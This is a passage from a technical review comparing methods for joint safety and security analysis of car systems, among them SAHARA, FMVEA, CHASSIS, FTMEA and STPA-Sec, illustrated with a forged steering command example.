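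The method lets engineers check that every safety goal has attack tests. Wolschke and colleagues conclude that it also makes security testing complete. That is too strong, because the method won't generate a test for an attack that is missing from the library and unrelated to any listed goal. Running the attacks was outside the scope of their work, so the counts show how many tests the method generates, but not whether those tests find more weaknesses than ordinary penetration testing.

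### What the standards leave open

ISO 26262 (since its 2018 edition) and ISO/SAE 21434 both require communication channels between the safety and cybersecurity teams, but neither specifies how to use them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) puts its guidance on the interaction with cybersecurity in an "informative" annex, which companies don't have to follow. Abouelnaga and Jakobs observe that ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes what a TARA must do but not how to do it. A company can therefore comply with both standards while its teams exchange very little useful information.

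Industry guidance has filled part of this gap. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), published by the German carmakers' association, treats HARA and TARA as separate methods and tells engineers to consider the results of both in later analyses. It also recommends, but does not require, that companies link their findings across suppliers in a synchronised and traceable way.

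Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, in *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, propose something more definite. They name eight synchronisation points and the documents that the teams should compare at each:

| Stage | From the safety team | From the security team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function definition | Item definition | Item definition |
| 2. Function definition | HARA report | Cybersecurity goals |
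| 3. Architecture | Functional safety concept | Cybersecurity concept |
| 4. System design | Technical safety concept | Refined cybersecurity specification |
| 5–7. Component, integration and functional verification | Integration and test strategy | Integration and verification specification |
| 8. Validation | Safety validation specification | Validation specification |

The teams compare test plans rather than test reports, because a problem found in testing goes back to the design phase anyway. Skoglund and colleagues consider eight points the minimum for keeping the processes aligned. They had not evaluated the proposal, but suggest comparing its total effort with that of a looser process and a fully merged one.

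The second point may come too late for its purpose. By the time cybersecurity goals exist, the security team has already rated impacts and attack paths, and it has to redo that work if it misunderstood a hazard. Companies would benefit from adding the cross-check that Wolschke and colleagues describe, which comes after a first pass through the TARA, while the ratings are still easy to change.

### Common failures

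Researchers of joint analysis warn about much the same problems, although they don't measure how often these occur. The simplest problem is that teams share too little information. They then duplicate each other's work or reach conflicting conclusions, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*. In the steering example, the safety team might assume that a gateway filters all messages to the controller, while the security team assumes that the controller checks them itself. Each analysis would look sound, but nobody would have built either the filter or the check.

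Inconsistent severity ratings are harder to notice, because both teams may use the same numbers. ISO 26262 rates severity from 0 to 3. EVITA, an older European security analysis method that Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, rates safety severity from 0 to 4 and reserves the 4 for life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles. A 3 is therefore the highest rating in ISO 26262 but the second highest in EVITA. If the security team reads the steering's S3 as "major" instead of "severe", the risk value falls from 2 to 1, or from 4 to 3 if the attack has medium feasibility. The company may then decide that it doesn't need to act.

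A late threat analysis is probably the most expensive failure. If the security team first learns about the steering after the controller's hardware is final, it may find that the processor can't authenticate commands fast enough, and authentication may have to wait for the next car model.

### Combining the two analyses

Li and colleagues try to prevent these failures by running the HARA and the TARA as a single process. Their method builds on STPA, a technique for finding how accidents could arise from the commands that parts of a system give each other. The team defines the system and its assets once, draws the control structure, and looks for commands that would be unsafe or insecure because they are missing, unwanted, badly timed or of the wrong duration. For each one, the team builds a tree of causes. The tree starts with the components involved, then shows whether each could fail by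 accident or fall to a STRIDE threat, and ends with the path that the fault or the attacker would take.

They applied the method to automatic emergency braking on an experimental vehicle. One unsafe command was to brake when the obstacle ahead was still at a safe distance. One way an attacker could cause this was to connect to the car by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, take over its communications unit and send forged commands through the gateway to the brake controller. This attack scored 15 points, which is medium feasibility. A combined matrix converted this rating, a severity of 2 and a controllability of 3 into a single risk level of 6, which corresponds to ASIL C and a security risk of 4.

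The shared tree is useful because it shows a failing sensor and a forged message side by side as causes of the same accident. The combined matrix is more doubtful because it uses attack feasibility in place of exposure. The steering example has the highest severity and controllability ratings but very low feasibility, so the matrix puts it at level 5, which corresponds to ASIL B. An ordinary HARA gives ASIL D. A loose magnet in the torque sensor is just as dangerous when the cellular unit is hard to hack, so a carmaker that adopts the method would still need a separate HARA to set its ASILs.

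## Hazard analyses extended to threats: SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS

A company with a working safety analysis can extend it to cover attackers instead of starting a second analysis. SAHARA extends the HARA. FMVEA extends failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table in which engineers list how each part can fail. CHASSIS works from diagrams of how people use a system. Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017) note in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* that SAHARA users assess safety before security, while FMVEA and CHASSIS prescribe no order.

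Applied to the forged steering command, the methods give noticeably different results. The steering ratings below are again illustrative.

### SAHARA

SAHARA stands for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment. Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, combined the HARA with Microsoft's STRIDE scheme.

The method starts with an ordinary HARA, which gives self-steering at motorway speed an ASIL of D. The team then goes through the system looking for the six STRIDE types of threat. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University lists the property that each type violates:

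| Threat | Property violated | Example for the steering |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | The cellular unit sends a steering request under the parking assistant's identifier |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a genuine request on its way, or changes the stored torque limit |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Someone edits a log so that a unit seems to have sent a request it never sent |
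| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A protocol leaks the key that authenticates requests |
| Denial of service | Availability | One unit blocks the network, so no requests arrive |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An intruder in the cellular unit gains administrator rights |

Results depend on which threat types the team considers for each part of the system. Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns*, analysed an electric power steering system with two motors. They treated the steering request as a data flow, and under their rules only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow. A team that examines only the message would therefore find an altered command, but could miss a forged one (spoofing) unless it also examines the units that send messages. *Security Analysis Threat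 Models*, from the open-source car software project Eclipse S-CORE, lists all six types for every message. This gives engineers more entries to rule out, but makes spoofing harder to overlook.

Next, the team rates each threat by the resources (R) and know-how (K) it requires and by its criticality (T). Together these ratings determine a security level, much as severity, exposure and controllability determine an ASIL. A critical threat that requires few resources and little know-how gets the highest level. Forging a steering command remotely takes ordinary computers but a lot of know-how, so it gets a lower level than an equally critical attack that any driver could carry out. Macher and colleagues intend the classification to help engineers decide how many countermeasures to consider.

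Threats with a criticality above 2 also go to the safety engineers for further analysis. The forged command qualifies because it can kill people. The resources and know-how the attack requires don't affect this decision, which seems right. The safety engineers therefore examine an attack that a company could have accepted under the TARA, which gave it a risk value of only 2.

The criticality threshold works less well for threats that only make other threats easier. An attacker may need to read the steering messages to learn their format before forging a command, but reading them harms nobody by itself, so the team would give this threat a low criticality and leave it out of the safety analysis. The security team should tell the safety team which low-rated threats make a critical one easier.

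Macher and colleagues tried SAHARA on a battery management system. *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering* (Paul, 2016), a review of research from a European industrial project, reports that SAHARA identified 34% more hazardous situations than the HARA alone. This suggests that the extra step is worth the effort, but the percentage depends on how thorough the first HARA was, and it comes from a single system analysed by the method's own developers. SAHARA would probably find fewer new hazards in the steering system. A forged command leads to self-steering and a blocked network leads to loss of assistance, but a competent HARA already includes both hazards, so SAHARA would mostly add new causes for them.

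The team can find new hazards because it applies STRIDE to the system itself. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) follows a different approach, which Bosch engineers proposed in 2019, and derives the threat analysis from the HARA results. This keeps security engineers focused on what can hurt people. However, if a hazard is missing from the HARA, the threats that lead to it are likely to be missing from the threat analysis too.

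Dobaj and colleagues name SAHARA as a rating scheme that companies may use under ISO/SAE 21434, although they chose HEAVENS for their own case. But SAHARA covers only part of a TARA. It has one criticality rating, where the standard calls for four separate impact ratings, and no step for working out attack paths. STRIDE doesn't provide attack paths either, since it identifies the type of threat but not how an attacker would carry it out. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) proposes linking STRIDE to CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, and notes that research on cars has rarely explored the combination.

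### FMVEA

In an FMEA, engineers list each component's failure modes, the ways it could stop doing its job. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives the example of a bearing that cracks. For each failure mode, the engineers record its causes and effects, then score how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

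FMVEA, short for failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis, dates from 2014. It adds threat modes, the ways in which an attacker could misuse a component, to the same table. For a failure the team looks for a physical or software cause, and for a threat it looks for a vulnerability and someone who might exploit it. The risk number is severity multiplied by probability. For attacks, as Chockalingam and colleagues explain, the probability is a sum of four ratings:

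attack probability = motivation + capabilities + reachability + unusualness

The first two describe the attacker and the other two describe the system. Unusualness has to be scored in reverse, with common systems scoring highest, because otherwise rare equipment would look easier to attack.

Suppose a team rates severity from 1 to 4 and each of the four attack factors from 1 to 3, so that the attack probability lies between 4 and 12. It gives the forged command a 2 for motivation, a 3 for capabilities, a 3 for reachability because the car is online, and a 2 for unusualness, which makes 10. It rates failures on the same range from 4 to 12 and gives a rare memory error a 5. Two rows of the table could then look like this:

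| | Failure mode | Threat mode |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Steering controller | Steering controller |
| What goes wrong | Calculates the wrong torque | Accepts a forged command |
| Cause or vulnerability | Memory error | No authentication of commands |
| Effect | Car leaves its lane | Car leaves its lane |
| Severity | 4 | 4 |
| Probability | 5 | 10 |
| **Risk number** | **20** | **40** |

Because both rows of the shared table have the same effect, the two teams can't give the same accident different severities, a common failure of separate analyses. The table also draws attention to measures that would help in both cases, such as a cap on the motor's torque.

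The risk numbers are much less useful. The forged command scores twice as high as the memory error, but it isn't necessarily twice as dangerous or likely. The 5 could come from a measured failure rate, while the 10 is a sum of four opinions. If the team had used a different scale for failures, the memory error could have scored higher.

Adding the attack ratings can also understate how much a design change reduces risk. Suppose the carmaker removes the cellular unit and reachability falls from 3 to 1. The attack probability drops from 10 to 8 and the risk number from 40 to 32, only a fifth, even though nobody can attack the steering over the internet any more. An attacker needs both the ability to forge a command and a way to deliver it, but a sum lets a high score for one make up for a low score for the other. If the team multiplied the ratings instead, their product would fall from 36 to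 12.

The points scale in ISO/SAE 21434 also uses a sum, but the objection is weaker there because the points represent kinds of effort an attack requires, and it makes some sense to add these. The scale also leaves out motivation.

Multiplying severity by probability creates another problem, which FMVEA shares with ordinary FMEA. *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022) criticises risk priority numbers because very different combinations of ratings can give the same product, so a team may overlook a serious risk. In the steering table, a fatal failure (severity 4) with a probability of 5 would score 20, the same as an attack with a severity of 2 and a probability of 10.

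### Attacks that pass through several components

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes FMEA as a bottom-up method that works block by block. This suits faults like a cracked bearing, whose effects engineers can trace upwards through the machine. But the steering attack passes through the cellular unit, the gateway and the controller, so an FMVEA splits it across at least three rows.

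An engineer filling in the row for the cellular unit may write "intruder runs own software" and give the effect as loss of the phone connection, with a low severity. The engineer would rate the row 4 only if they already knew that the intruder could reach the steering from there. The table records a known attack path well but gives little help in finding one. Paul's review describes a 2015 railway study in which Chen and colleagues used FMVEA together with attack trees, explained the limitations of both, and proposed a new framework for tracing cyberattacks to their physical consequences.

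Combined fault and attack trees handle such paths better. Engineers start with a fault tree for an accident such as unrequested steering torque. Wherever an attack could also cause one of the failures, they attach an attack tree through an OR gate. They then look for the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the accident. In one version that Chockalingam and colleagues describe, the extended component fault tree, a set of only failures gets a probability, a set of only attack steps gets a rating, and a mixed set gets both. For example, if a forged command can cause an accident only when the torque cap has also failed, engineers report the probability that the cap fails and a rating for the attack. This pair is hard to rank against a plain probability, but it is less misleading than a single number.

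### CHASSIS and the comparison with FMVEA

CHASSIS, short for combined harm assessment of safety and security for information systems, has no risk formula. The team first draws use cases, diagrams that show who uses the system and for what. In one use case for the steering, the parking assistant sends the controller a request to turn the wheels.

The team then draws misuse cases, which show how faults or attackers could make the same function cause harm. In a misuse case for faults, a sensor reports the wrong wheel angle and the car steers into a parked one. In a misuse case for attackers, someone sends the controller a request that appears to come from the parking assistant while the car is on a motorway. With CHASSIS, the team finds the forged command by examining the legitimate function it imitates, and a driver or mechanic can follow the diagram without knowing how the network is built.

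Finally, the engineers discuss conflicts between the proposed countermeasures. Neither a SAHARA rating nor an FMVEA row would have prompted this discussion. Security engineers may want the controller to reject any request that lacks a valid key. Safety engineers may reply that if a workshop installed a replacement controller without the right key, that controller would reject genuine requests too. They could agree that a controller without the right key should still assist the driver using its own torque sensor, but ignore all outside requests.

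In 2015, Schmittner and colleagues applied FMVEA and CHASSIS to the same automotive case. According to Paul's summary, they found that CHASSIS uses one technique for safety and security but still assesses them separately, so the teams need to exchange results throughout development. They also concluded that both methods need a unified risk rating for failures and threats. FMVEA already lists failures and threats in one table and calculates a risk number for each, so their conclusion supports the view that these numbers are not truly comparable.

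Schmittner and colleagues also found that neither method explains how to keep an analysis up to date. When someone discovers a new vulnerability, a team using FMVEA can at least look up the affected component and recalculate its rows. A team using CHASSIS has to work out which diagrams and earlier trade-offs relied on an assumption that no longer holds.

The comparison is useful mainly for these criticisms, because a single case can't show which method finds more of the threats that matter, and Schmittner had also led the work on FMVEA.

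### FTMEA: measuring how failures and threats interact

Every rating so far depends on expert judgement. In March 2026, Bosch engineers Armato, Khatun and Fischer tried to reduce this dependence in *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, which presents a method for car chips. They object that FMVEA relies on experts or on qualitative mapping to determine how failures and threats affect each other, and they try to measure these effects from the circuit's design.

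The team lists failure modes and threat modes, gives them the usual FMEA scores from 1 to 10, and looks for effects that both can cause. It then estimates how far each safety measure helps or hinders security, and the reverse. These estimates, called cross-domain correlation factors, range from −1 for a harmful influence to 1 for a fully helpful one. Factors for preventive measures correct the occurrence score O, and factors for detection measures correct the detection score D, for which a high score means that a problem is hard to detect. The formula for detection is:

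D_corr = D − D × (sum of the factors), rounded down and kept between 1 and 10

The formula for occurrence has the same form. The new risk priority number is S × O_corr × D_corr, where S is severity.

Suppose security engineers add an authentication code to every steering command. The code is meant to stop forged commands, but it also detects commands garbled by electrical noise. Garbled commands originally had a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 6, for a risk priority number of 180. A factor of 0.5 lowers the detection score to 3 and the risk priority number to 90. A broken torque sensor with the same original scores stays at 180 because authentication doesn't help detect it. The team should therefore deal with the sensor first, whereas an ordinary FMEA would have ranked the two failures equally.

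Armato and colleagues applied the method to a chip that sends sensor data to a car's control unit. One of its registers stores calibration values, and a wrong value there could make the car brake for no reason. The designers protected the register with a parity check, a simple test for corrupted bits, and with a lock that blocks changes unless the sender has a secret key. The lock is a security measure, but Armato and colleagues found that it also fully covers accidental writes to the register. Another countermeasure against attackers partly covers faults in the circuitry that handles writes. The detection scores for both failure modes improved, and the team concluded that the original analysis had overestimated these risks. Full coverage corresponds to a factor of 1, which lowers the detection score to its minimum of 1. If the score had been 6, the risk priority number would fall by five-sixths.

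They obtained the factors by comparing the part of the circuit through which random faults can affect an output with the part an attacker can control. The larger the overlap, the higher the factor. They also calculated how much harder the lock makes it to change the register from outside. Another team with the same circuit design and tools could repeat these measurements, which is an advance over scores agreed in a meeting.

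In the case study, the factors come from analysis of the circuit's structure, and Armato and colleagues leave a comparison with dynamic simulations to future work. This is thinner evidence than the paper's abstract suggests when it describes the factors as validated against data from deliberately injected faults and attacks.

The formula also tends to understate risks. It always rounds down, so a factor of just 0.05 reduces a detection score of 3 to 2, which cuts the risk priority number by a third. A harmful factor of −0.3 should raise the score from 3 to 3.9, but rounding returns it to 3, so the table doesn't show the harm. Because the formula adds factors together, two measures with factors of 0.6 total 1.2 and produce the best possible detection score. If each measure independently caught 60% of failures, 16% would still escape both.

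A more serious weakness is that one of the case study's scores is reasonable only if the lock works. The threat to the register gets an occurrence score of 1, the lowest possible, because the lock is there to prevent it. But an attacker who obtains the key can unlock the register, and a workshop that forgets to lock it after calibration leaves it unprotected against both attacks and accidents. The team should therefore calculate the risk priority numbers a second time, assuming the lock has failed.

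### Choosing a method

A carmaker that has just finished a HARA for a new function should probably start with SAHARA. It requires little more than the item definition and a few hours with a security engineer, and its criticality threshold ensures that every threat to life the team has found is passed to the safety engineers. The carmaker still needs a TARA to comply with ISO/SAE 21434, but can build it from the SAHARA threats.

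CHASSIS suits an earlier stage, when people are still deciding what the product should do, or a project whose safety and security engineers know little about each other's work. It is a poor choice for a team that has to rank many threats quickly.

FMVEA becomes useful once the architecture is fixed, especially for suppliers that already maintain an FMEA for each component. They would benefit from keeping the shared table but sorting failures and threats separately, and from replacing the four-part sum with attack feasibility from ISO/SAE 21434. For functions that depend on several barriers, such as a gateway, authentication and a torque cap, a combined tree shows more clearly what has to go wrong at the same time.

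FTMEA is for chip designers. Armato and colleagues acknowledge that accurate factors require a lot of expert time, specialised tools and test campaigns, which are hard to justify early in a design. A carmaker could still check in its own reviews which accidental failures each security measure also catches and which it makes worse.

These methods work best when engineers can identify a part that has failed or that an attacker has compromised. They are less suited to accidents in which every part works as designed. STPA and its security extension, STPA-Sec, address those accidents.

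## STPA-Sec and its variants

A car can steer itself out of its lane even when every part works as designed. Suppose the parking assistant is allowed to turn the wheels only when the car is stationary. On a motorway, the unit that reports the car's speed restarts and, as its specification allows, sends a zero until it has a new reading. The driver accidentally presses the parking button at that moment, the assistant requests a turn, and the steering controller carries it out. An FMEA would not list this accident because no part failed.

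Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover such cases. Leveson explains in *What is STPA?* (2013) that older hazard analyses rest on reliability theory, whereas STPA rests on systems theory. In her model, accidents come from inadequate control. A car might leave its lane because whatever should have kept it there broke, but also because it received wrong information or because its designers had planned for a different situation.

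Google engineers use STPA to prevent outages. Their article *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX, gives four conditions for control, taken from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. The parking assistant had a goal and a way to act, but its model of the car was wrong because the speed reading was wrong.

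### The four steps

*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) describes STPA as four steps. A team can apply them to the power steering as follows.

The team first lists losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders cannot accept, such as death or injury. It then lists the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, for example "the car leaves its lane without the driver intending it". This definition does not require a malfunction, as the one in ISO 26262 does, so it also covers forged commands. The worst-case assumption avoids the HARA's problem with rare situations. The team then inverts each hazard to get a constraint, here that the car must not leave its lane unless the driver intends it.

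The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The driver and the parking assistant send requests to the steering controller, which commands the motor. Readings of torque, wheel angle and speed are sent back as feedback. The diagram can also include people and organisations, such as the workshop that calibrates the controller and the engineers who release its software.

In the third step, the team takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the command "apply assist torque":

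| The command is | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The driver turns into a bend and gets no assistance | The wheel is suddenly heavy and the car may run wide |
| Given wrongly | The motor turns the wheel while the driver holds it straight | The car leaves its lane |
| Given at the wrong time | Assistance arrives late, when the driver is already steering back | The car swerves |
| Given for too long | Torque continues after the driver has finished turning | The car keeps turning |

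Stopping too soon belongs in the last row, since assistance that ends halfway through a bend is also dangerous. The four possibilities resemble the guidewords of a HARA, and a competent HARA would already include most of these results. STPA adds more in its fourth step, when the team works out loss scenarios, which are the ways each unsafe command could come about.

Google's engineers look for these in four places. For torque that the driver has not requested, they could find the following:

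- The controller behaves wrongly, because of a software error or because its designers let it obey parking requests without checking the speed.
- The feedback is wrong. The magnet in the torque sensor has come loose, or the speed reading is zero on a motorway.
- The command does not get through. The controller tells the motor to stop, but the message is lost and the motor continues with the last value it received.
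- The motor behaves wrongly and turns without any command, because of a fault in its electronics.

Each scenario leads to a requirement. For instance, the speed unit should mark its readings as invalid until it has a fresh one, and the controller should reject parking requests when it has no valid speed reading.

### Starting from losses instead of attackers

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended the method to attacks under the name STPA-Sec. The steps stay almost the same, with "vulnerabilities" often replacing "hazards". The main change is in the fourth step, where the team adds deliberate causes to the loss scenarios. An attacker could replace the controller's software, send a false speed reading, block the motor's stop command, or reprogram the motor's electronics. An intruder in the cellular unit could cause the parking accident on purpose by reporting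 a speed of zero and then requesting a turn.

In a TARA, analysts also consider damage early, but they soon turn to attack paths. Young and Leveson want security, operations and domain experts to look first at the system structure that allows a vulnerable state, and only later at the threats that exploit it.

They argue, partly on practical grounds, that a system has a few unacceptable losses but a very long and constantly changing list of possible threats. Designers can change the system but have little influence over who attacks it. One good constraint can also stop many attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Yu and colleagues compare this to reinforcing a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

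The order of work also affects what engineers decide to protect. A team that starts with remote attacks may concentrate on keeping intruders out of the network and leave a steering controller inside it that obeys any message. The Jeep's gateway chip was a barrier against such intruders. A team that started with "the car follows a steering command that nobody in it gave" would have had a reason to ask what would happen if the gateway stopped working.

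Leveson's chapter *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020) argues for a single definition that covers both safety and security. She wants security engineers to look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

The argument is convincing about consequences but less convincing about countermeasures. A simple checksum catches a message garbled by electrical noise, but an attacker can calculate a valid checksum for a forged one. Comparing the speed reading with a second sensor's catches a restart, but may not stop an intruder who can forge both. The castle comparison has the same weakness, because the right wall depends on whether the enemy has ladders or cannon. Young and Leveson do include attackers, but a team that waits too long to consider them runs into the usual problems of a late threat analysis.

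STPA-Sec also has no way to rank its results by likelihood or difficulty. Kolb and colleagues classify the analysis built on Leveson's accident model as purely qualitative. A team can trace each scenario to a loss and deal with the worst losses first, but this doesn't help much if thirty scenarios all end in a fatal crash. So a carmaker still needs the attack feasibility ratings of a TARA.

### Gaps in the treatment of security

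Schmittner, who had led the work on FMVEA, tried STPA-Sec with Ma and Puschner on the battery management system of a hybrid car. They described their problems with the method in *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016). Yu and colleagues summarise three of them.

One limitation of STPA-Sec is that it tells engineers to consider attacks in the fourth step but gives them little help in thinking of any. Schmittner and his colleagues added prompts, such as tampered feedback, a manipulated control algorithm and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. They reported that their changes helped them better identify high-level security scenarios in a self-optimising battery system.

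STPA-Sec also leaves out exchanges of data that are not directly involved in controlling the process. For example, the steering controller may send diagnostic records to a workshop, and those records may contain the key that authenticates steering commands. The control diagram may omit this route because it carries no commands, but anyone who reads the key can later forge steering commands.

The third problem is that the method does not cover properties such as confidentiality well. A leak of a driver's location history, for example, is itself a loss, even though it involves no unsafe command.

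Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen found in 2019 that engineers using STPA-Sec could overlook essential security issues, and recommended combining it with threat models based on data flows. Wei and Madnick applied STPA-Sec and CHASSIS to over-the-air software updates for cars. Yu and colleagues report that Wei and Madnick identified more hazards with STPA-Sec but found CHASSIS better for following information through its lifecycle. This fits the other criticisms, since CHASSIS starts from how people use a system and not only from what controls what.

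### STPA-SafeSec

*STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) merges STPA and STPA-Sec into one procedure with two additions. The analysis team writes security constraints as well as safety constraints, so the analysis can cover security problems that hurt nobody. The team also maps the abstract control diagram onto the real components.

The mapping is useful because a control diagram doesn't show which signals share equipment. In the steering diagram, the speed reading and the parking request are separate arrows, but in the car both may travel over the same network behind the same gateway. An intruder who gets past the gateway can then forge both, so checking the request against the speed no longer protects the controller. Safety engineers would call this a common cause, but they can find it only if they know which cables and units the arrows represent.

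The case study for STPA-SafeSec is synchronous islanding, in which a section of the power grid runs on its own generators but stays in step with the main grid so that it can reconnect smoothly. According to Kolb and colleagues, such an analysis produces potential hazards and undesired behaviours, without probabilities. STPA-SafeSec is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for ranking them. *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* presents a later variant for critical infrastructure that adds an explicit model of the adversary.

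### The data-flow extension

Yu and colleagues went further and replaced the control diagram with a diagram of functions and the data that passes between them. Analysts using this extension, STPA-DFSec, ask what happens if a function doesn't run, runs under the wrong conditions, or misses its time limit. They then look for causes in the function itself and in its surroundings, which include its inputs, the way other functions call it, the available computing power and the communication links. They use confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts from the first step.

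They compared the extension with STPA-Sec on a system that locks and unlocks a car by smartphone. The system consists of the phone, a cloud server and a controller in the door, and the analysis also included the user and the manufacturer. The losses were theft of the car or its contents and damage to the manufacturer's reputation. They identified three vulnerabilities: the car stays unlocked without anyone noticing, the user notices that locking or unlocking has failed, and sensitive information leaks.

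The data-flow analysis included a counterpart to every scenario from the STPA-Sec analysis, as well as additional scenarios, such as one in which an attacker ties up the processor so that a function misses its time limit. STPA-Sec gave more detail about the circumstances, because many commands rely on the same function. Yu and colleagues conclude that their extension shows which function a problem occurs in, and they recommend it for engineers who design the technical structure. They recommend STPA-Sec, which shows the situation in which a problem occurs, for those who decide what the system should do.

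The comparison gives only limited support to the extension. The same people carried out both analyses, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. They also reused the three vulnerabilities from the data-flow analysis in the STPA-Sec analysis. With leaks already on the list, STPA-Sec did find a confidentiality problem, in which the door controller registers with the server in a way that could expose its identifier. Part of the gap may therefore come from the losses and vulnerabilities a team lists at the start, which it can correct without a new kind of diagram. The study also excluded random failures and development errors, so it did not test joint work on safety and security.

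Data-flow diagrams have a drawback too. Google's engineers relied on them for years, but switched to control diagrams because the data-flow diagrams had become too complex to analyse. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* shows a data-flow diagram with 33 boxes, which is simple by Google's standards, whereas a typical control diagram there has 10 to 15. A carmaker could reasonably use a control diagram for the whole steering system and draw data flows only where secrets matter, such as in key storage, diagnostics and software updates.

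### Using loss scenarios in a threat analysis

A team can use the results of STPA as input to a TARA instead of extending STPA to cover security. *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* describes a trial on Apollo, an open-source system for self-driving cars. The team identified four hazards in a HARA and then used STPA to find 21 loss scenarios. In one, the planning software passes a faulty trajectory to the control software, and the car brakes too weakly to avoid a collision.

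Each scenario shows which assets need protection, in this case the two pieces of software, the message between them and the computer they run on. It also shows whether the property at stake is integrity, because a value is wrong, or availability, because a value is missing. A program then searched a model of the vehicle for ways an attacker could cause the scenarios and listed 246 attack paths, including some that nobody had reported before.

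The 246 paths are possible attacks that engineers have to block or explain, not attacks that anyone has carried out. Like any threat analysis derived from a safety analysis, the list is only as complete as the scenarios it starts from, here 21, and it leaves out breaches of confidentiality. Still, the arrangement makes good use of both methods, because safety engineers identify dangerous interactions and security engineers can rate how feasible each path is.

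### Cost and yield

The best-known figures on how much effort STPA takes come from Google. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports on a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, which would be about five person-months at half time. They found defects in a Google service, and an analysis at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

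Google continued to use the method. In the article published by USENIX, its engineers estimate that each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time and say they have found hundreds of scenarios before these caused outages. Their main example is a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources when the service uses less than its quota. In 2021 the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service, and it calculated a quota below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody received a warning about the pending cut. The cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

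The program worked as designed throughout. Its designers had paid close attention to how it calculated quotas, but much less to the usage figure it used to calculate them. Google's engineers report the same pattern elsewhere, and say that feedback is often less well understood than commands. Holthaus recalls a control diagram with only four boxes that immediately showed that a controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

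A small analysis can take little time. *STPA for Program Management*, a 2025 workshop talk, covers a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for roughly an hour a week over four months, about 50 hours in total. The speakers called the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

Learning the method takes longer than these figures suggest. Holthaus writes that beginners need guidance from someone with experience, and that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw useful control diagrams. Google's three-day workshop on the whole method filled within days, but only about half of the people who registered came, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems. A carmaker will underestimate the effort its first few analyses take if it counts only the hours of analysis and leaves out training.

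The figure of four incidents needs some caution too, because it is a judgement about what would have happened, and Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. No second team spent the same five months on FMEA or on reviewing past outages, so the pilot shows that STPA can be worth the effort, but not that it is worth more than the alternatives.

The pilot is much weaker evidence for security. It concerned the reliability of a service, and its yield was measured in incidents rather than in attacks found or prevented. Some of the benefit probably carries over, because a false usage figure does the same damage if an intruder plants it. But a reliability engineer can stop after finding that the figure might be wrong and that nobody would notice, while a security engineer also has to work out who could falsify it, by what route and with how much effort. Google's results do not show whether STPA-Sec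 helps with that. A better test would give the same steering system to one team using STPA-Sec and another using attack trees, then have penetration testers attack it and check which team had listed the routes that worked.

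## Resolving conflicts between safety and security requirements

Whichever method a carmaker uses to find hazards and threats, some of the safety requirements for the steering controller contradict the security requirements. Most published co-engineering methods don't resolve such conflicts, so engineers need a separate procedure, such as TOMSAC, published in 2024.

### Four kinds of interaction

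In a 2010 French doctoral thesis, Piètre-Cambacédès distinguished four ways safety and security can interact. Kriaa and colleagues published them in English in 2015.

- Conditional dependency means that engineers can meet one requirement only if they also meet another. The steering's torque cap, for instance, depends on protection of the stored limit.
- Reinforcement means that a measure for one field also helps the other. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that software with undefined behaviour is more likely to be insecure as well as unsafe, so a coding rule against it serves both teams.
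- Antagonism means that requirements or measures conflict. Kolb and colleagues give the example of passwords, which protect patients' medical data but get in the way during an emergency.
- Independence means that neither affects the other. Encrypting a driver's location history makes no difference to the torque sensor.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, who developed TOMSAC, add two relations between failures and attacks. A failure can enable an attack, as when a false fire alarm unlocks a building's doors. It can also block one, as when a broken cellular unit leaves a remote attacker with no route to the steering.

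### Authentication on the CAN network

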